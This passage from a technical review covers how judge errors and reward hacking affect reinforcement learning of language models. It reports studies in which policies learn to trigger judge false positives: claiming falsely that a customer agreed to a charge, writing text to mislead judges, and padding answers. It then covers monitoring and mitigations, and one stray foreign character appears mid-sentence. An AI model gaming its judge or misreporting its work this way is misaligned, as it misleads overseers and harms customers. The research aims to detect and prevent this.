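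Tolerance also varies between models. Two often-cited results come from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an October review of 58 studies. The 2025 experiment reversed the rewards for a share of mathematics questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. The corresponding values of $J$ are 0.2 and 0.4, so Llama did worse despite having the better signal. The experiment used PPO instead of GRPO, so it isn't a direct test of the formula.

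*Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026), which Gupta and Joshi also review, reports that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The setup penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point and omitted GRPO's clipping rule. Restoring the rule recovered about six points in a short test, so the training setup accounted for part of the drop.

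$J$ does not account for the random variation that comes from training on small groups. Rad and colleagues show that this variation shrinks only with the square root of the group size. A lower $J$ weakens the signal without removing the variation, so a run could drift in the wrong direction even though its average direction is right. This might explain some of the differences between models, but none of these experiments tested it.

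### Errors that repeat on the same task

A judge may get the same task wrong every time, for instance because its reference answer is wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose reference answers were the model's own mistakes. Earlier work had reported large gains from training on this dataset. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct and removed those examples.

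On MATH-500, a model trained only on the remaining wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. The average drop grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, and the researchers found no safe level.

The average $J$ over all tasks hides this kind of error. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so each task has its own $J$. If 20% of the references are wrong and the checker is otherwise perfect, $J$ is 1 on 80% of tasks. On the other 20%, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts any answer that matches the wrong reference, so $J$ is zero or negative. Further training doesn't average these errors out, because the same mistake earns the reward every time.

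Gupta and Joshi use this difference to reconcile the conflicting results. Policies tolerated random reward flips but not wrong references that matched errors the model already tended to make. The model could easily earn rewards by repeating those errors, and its average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong references than with the correct ones. Flipping the reward for a question encourages all wrong answers to it rather than one in particular, which may have made the flips less harmful.

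Changing the training algorithm did not solve the problem. With half of the references wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO, including one that corrects for errors and was given the true error rates. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct references. The correction assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, but here they were not.

Some repeated errors do little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), in which incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs. These errors inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow during 800 training steps, so the policy apparently did not learn to produce more of them.

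### Errors that depend on the response

If a judge's errors are random, its false-positive and false-negative rates stay the same throughout training, but if the errors depend on the response, those rates can change as the policy changes what it writes. Suppose the airline's judge rejects 10% of good bookings and overlooks an unconfirmed charge only when the closing message claims that the customer agreed. If 10% of bad attempts contain that claim at first, $J$ is 0.8. If the policy learns to include it in 95% of bad attempts, $J$ falls to −0.05, even though the judge hasn't changed.

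Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by adding them to a perfect checker of arithmetic answers. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result. A rule that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark had a similar effect, because the policy stopped using the mark and then learned normally. Systematic false positives were more harmful. Accuracy either levelled off too early or collapsed, depending on which wrong answers the checker accepted.

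The error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these would happen. A checker that accepted wrong answers in a symmetric range around the correct one caused accuracy to level off. An asymmetric version made fewer errors but caused a collapse.

### Why no single accuracy is safe

One result does look like a threshold. According to Gupta and Joshi, *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures match the scores of two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on a test of 2,000 answers, half of them correct.

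On a balanced test like this, $J$ is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 81% gives a $J$ of 0.62. Random errors at that level should slow learning but not reverse it. The harm therefore probably came from the kind of errors the judges made, and another judge with the same accuracy could be harmless.

Accuracy also depends on the test. The same two judges scored only 51.5% and 72.4% on a harder set, built from answers on which strong models disagreed. The widely used program math-verify scored 67.0% on the easier set, far below the apparent threshold, yet Zhu and Kang used it to train their successful policies. It scored low mainly because it handles multiple-choice and free-text answers badly, and a developer can leave those out. Gupta and Joshi also find that rule-based math checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers.

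Error rates from different studies may not measure the same thing. *TTRL* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's most common answer to a question as the reference and rewards answers that match it. At the start of training, only 37% of the references were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer rarely matched a wrong reference. The same training run could therefore be reported as having 63% noise or 8% noise.

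Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one was more often wrong when it judged a result correct. The policy trained with the smaller judge peaked early and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run and graded a different policy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of other differences between the judges. Plesner and colleagues decline to set a threshold for tolerable judge error.

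Measuring $J$ is therefore more useful for rejecting a judge than for approving one. If $J$ is near zero or negative on a type of task, more training on those tasks won't help. If $J$ is high, the airline still has to check whether the errors cluster on particular routes or kinds of message.

### Flipped pairs in DPO

In DPO, a judge error swaps the preferred and rejected members of a pair. If the judge swaps a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs at random, the swapped pairs partly cancel the correct ones, and the expected gradient at the start of training is $1-2\varepsilon$ times what it would be without errors. This factor equals $J$ for a judge whose two error rates are both $\varepsilon$, so the limit is again 50%.

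A designer who knows $\varepsilon$ can correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for this method, called robust DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for the pair as the judge labelled it, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss for the reverse order. Averaged over correct and reversed labels, the weight on the wrong order is $-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero. The weight on the right order is $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$, which becomes one after dividing by the denominator. The average loss is therefore the same as with correct labels, but the update is noisier. At 30% reversals, for example, the two weights are 1.75 and −0.75.

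Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared this correction with several others. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model on 19,852 pairs, with a share of them reversed at random. A reward model then compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original pairs, so 50% means equally good:

| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
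|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Ordinary DPO's performance fell at every noise level. Robust DPO recovered part of the drop, while label smoothing made it worse, even though both methods received the true flip rate. Label smoothing weakens the training signal from correct pairs as well as reversed ones, which may explain its poor results.

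The two most successful methods estimate which pairs are mislabeled. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives each pair a weight from 0 to 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 ignores it, and 0 reverses it. The method lowers the weight when the policy strongly favors the response labeled worse. PLC-DPO mixes each pair with its reversed version, using a fixed formula based on how strongly the policy favors the response labeled better.

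It is less clear whether the methods helped because they found the reversed pairs. Both also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers reversed no pairs, with win rates of 52.8% for RW-DPO and 53.8% for PLC-DPO. PLC-DPO also did as well as RW-DPO, even though it corrected reversed pairs no more often than chance, while RW-DPO corrected them about twice as often as chance.

A single verdict also provides too little information to detect many reversed labels. Suppose someone knew the true rewards of both outputs and初 thought a correct and a reversed label equally likely beforehand. Luo and colleagues prove that their best guess about whether the label was reversed would still be wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{d})$, where $d$ is the true difference in reward. This is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. For close pairs, a second judgement is therefore more promising than a better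 loss function.

These results again concern random errors, but Luo and colleagues also ran simulations in which the reversals depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angular error in the direction that DPO learned was 0.38 with random reversals and 0.59 with feature-dependent ones. The best correction method, RW-DPO, reduced the error only to 0.57, while training on correct labels gave 0.15. A judge that consistently favors long messages would cause errors of this kind. A designer can imitate them in a trial run, as *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) did by reversing pairs according to response length.

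Less research has examined errors in scores for individual qualities. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) uses a form of DPO that scores each segment of a response on several qualities. It allows for noise in the segments but leaves wrong scores on individual qualities to future work. In the airline example, such errors would come from a judge that grades efficiency well but often misreads rule compliance.

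### Evidence from agents

Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of how errors in checking multi-step agents affect the trained policy. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The evidence on agents came from audits, which look for faults in the checks but don't measure what a policy learns from those checks.

The closest training result is a second experiment by Zhu and Kang, in which models turned questions into database queries and revised them over several turns. The researchers checked 600 training examples from an existing dataset, corrected 372, and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on each version. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original examples. This suggests that wrong references harm multi-turn training too. However, the checker compared query results exactly, so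 the experiment doesn't show how a judge that misreads an attempt would affect training.

The success rate of Choudhury's household agents temporarily halved during training with noisy step scores. But the experiment did not measure how often the scores were wrong, so it can't link the drop to a particular error rate.

A judge's small errors on single steps can also add up over a long attempt. Suppose the airline's judge checks ten steps separately and accepts an attempt only if all ten pass. If it wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, and the errors are independent, it rejects 40% of good attempts. If it misses 20% of violations, it accepts about 13% of attempts that contain one violation. $J$ is then 0.75 for single steps but only 0.47 for whole attempts. Asking the judge one question about the whole attempt keeps false rejections from accumulating, but the judge then has to find a single bad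 step in a long transcript. The airline can compare the two methods by measuring $J$ for each on the same labelled attempts.

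## Limiting exploitation of the judge during training

An exploitable error is a wrong acceptance by the judge that the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi add that the policy must produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Random errors mostly slow learning, but exploitable errors teach the policy something unrelated to the task.

### How a rare false positive becomes common

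Suppose the airline's agent charges the card without asking in one of every 1,000 attempts, then writes that the customer agreed. The judge accepts 90% of these attempts. A designer who tests the judge on 500 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no false claims, and a single one would change the measured accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A training run with 300 updates and 256 attempts per update produces 76,800 attempts. About 77 would contain the false claim and about 69 of those would earn a reward, even if the claim didn't become more common during training.

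A rare claim that the judge wrongly rewards becomes more common during training, because each reward makes it more likely to appear in later attempts, where it is rewarded again. If every update raised the odds of the claim by 2%, 300 updates would multiply them by about 380, and the share of attempts containing it would grow from 0.1% to about 28%. The judge's accuracy measured before training barely reflects this error, because the claim was rare in the attempts used to measure it.

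GRPO strengthens the effect on hard tasks. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of a group of eight attempts, each accepted attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$. This advantage is 0.9 when four attempts are accepted and 2.5 when only the false claim is accepted.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a designer can predict which flaw a policy will exploit. They multiplied how often the starting policy produces a flaw by how often the judge accepts it:

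$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

A flaw's exposure is the expected number of attempts per update that contain the flaw and are still rewarded. It equals $N \times p \times \text{FPR}$, where $N$ is the number of attempts per update, $p$ is the share that contain the flaw, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that flaw. With 256 attempts per update, a flaw that appears in 4% of them and is accepted by the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1, compared with 0.7 for a flaw that appears in 0.3% and is accepted 95% of the time.

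The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems in 36 runs with seven judges. The policy exploited a flaw in the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure, but that flaw had the highest false-positive rate in only six. Higher overall accuracy did not prevent exploitation. A fine-tuned judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the original model, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one of three. Fine-tuning had made the judge more likely to accept some of the flaws.

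Only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the original policy contained any of these flaws, too few to study, so Lyu and colleagues added examples to the policy's fine-tuning data. Three control runs without the examples showed no exploitation in 300 updates. The experiment therefore supports the prediction rule but provides little evidence about how often exploitation arises naturally, and it covers only flaws the researchers already knew about.

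### Exploitation in training runs

The most obvious failure is a policy that stops answering. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) with a judge that gave yes/no verdicts on mathematics problems. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers, and the behavior was entrenched within about 170 updates.

Exploitation is harder to notice when the answers still look reasonable. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a judge checking each answer against written criteria. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers but supplied no rewards. Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three models rejected:

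$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,R_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

The sum runs over all criteria for all test questions, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check. $R_k$ is 1 if all three models reject it.

This share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Before training, only 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts wrongly credited a criterion.

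The share of new credits that are wrong can rise without any additional errors if the policy makes fewer real improvements. For example, 39 wrong credits out of 100 is 39%, but 39 out of 60 is 65%. In this case, however, the answers also got worse. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by update 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

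Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. For the airline, an example of the first mistake would be crediting "the customer confirmed the price and the charge" when the customer had confirmed only the price.

Training with a more capable judge can move the exploitation problem to the evaluation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as correct and trained smaller judges to imitate them. Some of these judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first, but after training both kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well.

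Every policy trained with a judge that did not reason eventually scored high with that judge and poorly with gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found text written to mislead a judge instead of useful answers. That policy also won about 90% of comparisons on a public creative-writing benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

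The reasoning judges had learned from the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the evaluating judge, so the evaluating judge was not independent of them. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, which may have helped the trick work on it too. A judge used to monitor training should therefore come from a different source than the training judge, and people still need to read some of the outputs.

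### Wrong verdicts and wrong rubrics

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward bad work if the criteria are poorly chosen. Mahmoud and colleagues found both misapplied criteria and flaws in the criteria themselves. After medical training with the stronger judge, three evaluator models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

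On scales from 1 to 7, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help explain this because they made adding material the easiest way to score higher. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to checking whether statements were true or unwanted content was absent.

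Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem when the reward did not involve a judge. Programs instead checked whether answers met constraints such as containing a set number of numerals. Across five model setups, training raised the share of constraints met from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The programs worked as intended, but they did not check whether the answer addressed the request.

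Their correction, CALIF, uses the frozen starting model to measure how likely an answer is when the model sees the request without the constraints. It compares that likelihood with those of two answers that the starting model wrote before training, one with the constraints and one without:

- Below the likelihood of the constrained answer, the policy gets only the program's reward.
- Between the two, it also gets a bonus of 0.1 if it met at least one constraint.
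- Above the likelihood of the unconstrained answer, it gets nothing, because repetitive text can have a very high likelihood.

CALIF kept quality at 4.6 but raised constraint satisfaction only to 34.6%. It suits tasks with a clear request and separate constraints, but Yoon and colleagues did not test it on agents.

The airline can tell the two problems apart by having staff review the same attempts twice, first applying the rubric strictly and then choosing the attempt they would prefer without it. If the judge gives credit for a confirmation that staff cannot find, the verdict is wrong, and a better judge may help. If staff agree with every verdict but prefer the attempt with the lower score, the airline has to change the rubric.

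### Monitoring a run

The designer needs at least one measure that never enters the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a protocol that grades a separate set of tasks every 20 updates, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. It records the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, the share of criteria that only the training judge credits, and the training reward. For the airline, a fuller set of measures would be:

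| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Training judge's average score | It nears the maximum while staff still find faults |
| Second judge's average score | It falls, or lags further behind the training judge's |
| Error rates on newly written attempts | The false-positive rate rises |
| Length of messages and number of steps | Both grow without better grades from staff |
| Tie rate and uniformity rate | They rise although the attempts differ in quality |

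Rising ties can also mean that the agent has mastered the tasks, so staff have to read some of the tied attempts. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, most policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually reached the top score of 9. At that point the designer can no longer tell from the training judge's scores whether anything is wrong.

Staff can estimate the judge's current error rates from two small samples. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of current attempts. Staff read 60 accepted attempts and find 12 bad, then read 60 rejected attempts and find 6 good. Accepted bad attempts are therefore 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the total, and rejected bad attempts are 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. The false-positive rate is 16/34, or 47%, even though the judge is right on 82% of all attempts. The same calculation gives a false-negative rate of 3%, so $J$ is 0.50.

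Reading 60 accepted attempts gives a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that affects 5% of such attempts. Finding rarer flaws requires a larger sample or a targeted search, such as reading attempts on which the two judges disagree. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides software that records agreement between judges for each set of criteria.

Developers should set a stopping rule before the run starts, because a rising training reward makes it tempting to continue. The airline could save the policy every 25 updates and stop when the second judge's score has fallen at two consecutive checks, or as soon as staff find a repeated violation that the judge accepts. It would then return to the last saved version without the problem. If the training judge's average rises from 4.3 to 4.5 to 4.7 while the second judge's falls from 4.0 to 3.8 to 3.6, the airline should examine the version that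 the second judge scored 4.0.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. At each check, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The method then measures how likely those answers are without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. A $\Delta$ close to zero means that the policy writes much the same answer whether or not it sees the rubric. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 updates of the point where the three stronger models gave their highest scores. With the weak judges, the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Because $\Delta$ follows scores based on the rubric, it cannot show that the rubric itself is wrong.

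A language model can also search the training outputs for suspicious patterns. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by giving judges known biases. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of the eight biases, and the auditing model flagged all six of those runs. The exploitation began after 68 to 478 updates, so a short trial run can miss a bias that a longer one would expose.

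### RaRE: two judges as the reward

Using two judges for the reward should make exploitation harder, because an output then has to fool both. RaRE is the two-judge method from *Judging the Judges* described earlier, published in October 2026. If $p_j(k)$ is the probability that judge $j$ assigns to rating $k$, the judge's expected rating, variance and confidence weight are:

$$E_j=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,p_j(k),\qquad V_j=\sum_{k=1}^{5}(k-E_j)^2\,p_j(k),\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

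The reward is the weighted average of the expected ratings, divided by five:

$$r=\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_jE_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

RaRE then measures disagreement as a share of the scale:

$$d=\frac{\max_j E_j-\min_j E_j}{4}$$

If $d$ exceeds a threshold, the method replaces the attempt's reward with the average reward of the remaining attempts in the group, so that the attempt's advantage is zero. The threshold for medical questions was 0.30, or 1.2 points.

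Suppose one judge misses the unconfirmed charge in attempt B and gives a 90% probability to a 5 and 10% to a 4. Its expected rating is 4.9, its variance is 0.09 and its weight is 0.92. The other judge suspects a problem and splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. Its expected rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The weighted average is 4.2, higher than the plain average of 3.95, because the judge that missed the charge is more confident. The disagreement is 1.9/4, or 0.48, so RaRE drops the attempt.

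The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and tested it on 3,931 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4o-mini graded the test, although it had also supplied rewards in some of the training runs, so the researchers regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family:

| Reward during training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
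| No training | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with dropping | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights only | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, full RaRE | 0.364 | 0.355 |

Neither plain averaging nor confidence weighting beat the best single judge without dropping. RaRE scored highest with both graders. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its only judge scored 0.031 lower when a different model graded it, which suggests that it had partly adapted to its judge. RaRE's score fell by 0.009, but the score of the policy trained with DeepSeek alone fell by a similar 0.007, so the stability may come from including DeepSeek rather than from combining two judges.

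RaRE's lead of 0.025 may also be partly due to chance. With the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, on a subset of 1,000 conversations, the score was 0.314 when the method dropped no attempts, 0.273 when it dropped 2% and 0.330 when it dropped 5%. Dropping 2% of attempts should not lower the score that much, so training runs probably differ considerably for other reasons. On difficult science questions, RaRE averaged 0.412 over five runs and the best single judge averaged 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

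Dropping attempts when the judges disagree can leave rule violations unpenalized. In four further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model as judges, the method dropped about a quarter of all attempts, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of them. In one case, an answer contradicted an essential criterion, and the judges rated it 4.99 and 1.96. The method discarded the correct low rating along with the wrong high one, so the policy received no penalty. For serious violations such as an unconfirmed charge, the airline would do better to send disputed attempts to staff or let either judge veto an attempt.

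The same experiments show how strongly judges can encourage long answers:

| Training judge | Average characters | Answers reaching 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% |

The penalty cut the average length by more than half, and the score on the 1,000-conversation subset rose from 0.296 to 0.314, so much of the extra text was unnecessary. The table covers only single judges, so it doesn't show whether RaRE reduces length. As with preference pairs, a length limit for the airline's agent should apply to its messages, not to the whole attempt.

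### When judges share errors

The main objection to groups of judges is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

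$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is zero if their errors are unrelated and one if they always err on the same items. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, so nine judges count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Two judges with that correlation count as 1.44, and however many were added, they would never count as more than 2.6.

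A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

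The result limits how far RaRE can protect against exploitation, but it doesn't contradict RaRE's gains, which came mainly from dropping disputed attempts rather than from counting votes. If both judges accept the false claim that the customer agreed, the attempt is not disputed and keeps its high reward. Training favours such outputs, so the judges' errors could become more correlated as the policy learns. Kohli studied fixed test questions and did not measure this.

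A designer can calculate the correlation between judges on the current policy's attempts before paying for another judge. A program that reads the booking log may protect better than a third language model because it does not rely on the agent's account of what happened.

### Retraining the judge, trusted checks and process rewards

Once staff find an exploit, they can train the judge to reject it. Gupta and Joshi report that in the *AdvJudge-Zero* experiments, this lowered the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses across two datasets. However, a new search found other outputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The training test also used only one policy and one judge.

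Changing the judge's instructions may not be enough. Liu and colleagues rewrote the evaluating judge's prompt to target the trick they had found, and the judge still missed it. In two of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a rule blocked the first flaw the policy had exploited. The policy then exploited another flaw, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 updates later than before. The airline therefore has to test the judge on new attempts after each repair and look for the flaw that is now easiest to exploit.

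Trusted checks can interrupt exploitation if they are frequent. Gupta and Joshi summarise a test by Egashira and colleagues that replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker every ten updates was enough when the fault had only caused accuracy to level off. Preventing a collapse required it every second update, and even then the policy kept producing the output that triggered the error. At 256 attempts per update, checking every second update in a run of 300 means checking 38,400 attempts. Staff could not label that many, but a program could check them all for a recorded confirmation.

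A process reward model can fill the gaps left by a trusted checker. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both correct and incorrect solutions. It consults the process reward model only when every attempt fails, so the model's scores are never weighed against a correct solution. Before training, every attempt by a 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed on 45.6% of problems in one mathematics dataset and 82.9% in a harder one.

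For step $j$ of attempt $i$, VeriGate adds up the model's scores from that step to the end, then standardises the sums across all steps in the group:

$$C_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i}r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{C_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(C)}{\mathrm{std}(C)}$$

The attempt has $S_i$ steps, and step $k$ has score $r_{i,k}$. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Gupta and Joshi report that the smaller policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when the process scores were the only reward.

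VeriGate uses the process reward model on the problems where the model's scores are least reliable. On the harder datasets, many correct solutions received low scores. Summing the step scores can also favour padding. If a failed attempt has ten steps scored 0.5 each, its first step gets 5.0. If it has four steps scored 0.9 each, its first step gets 3.6.

The method also depends on the checker to detect failures. The airline's database check passes some of the four attempts, including B, so VeriGate would use ordinary GRPO and the process reward model would never evaluate the unconfirmed charge.
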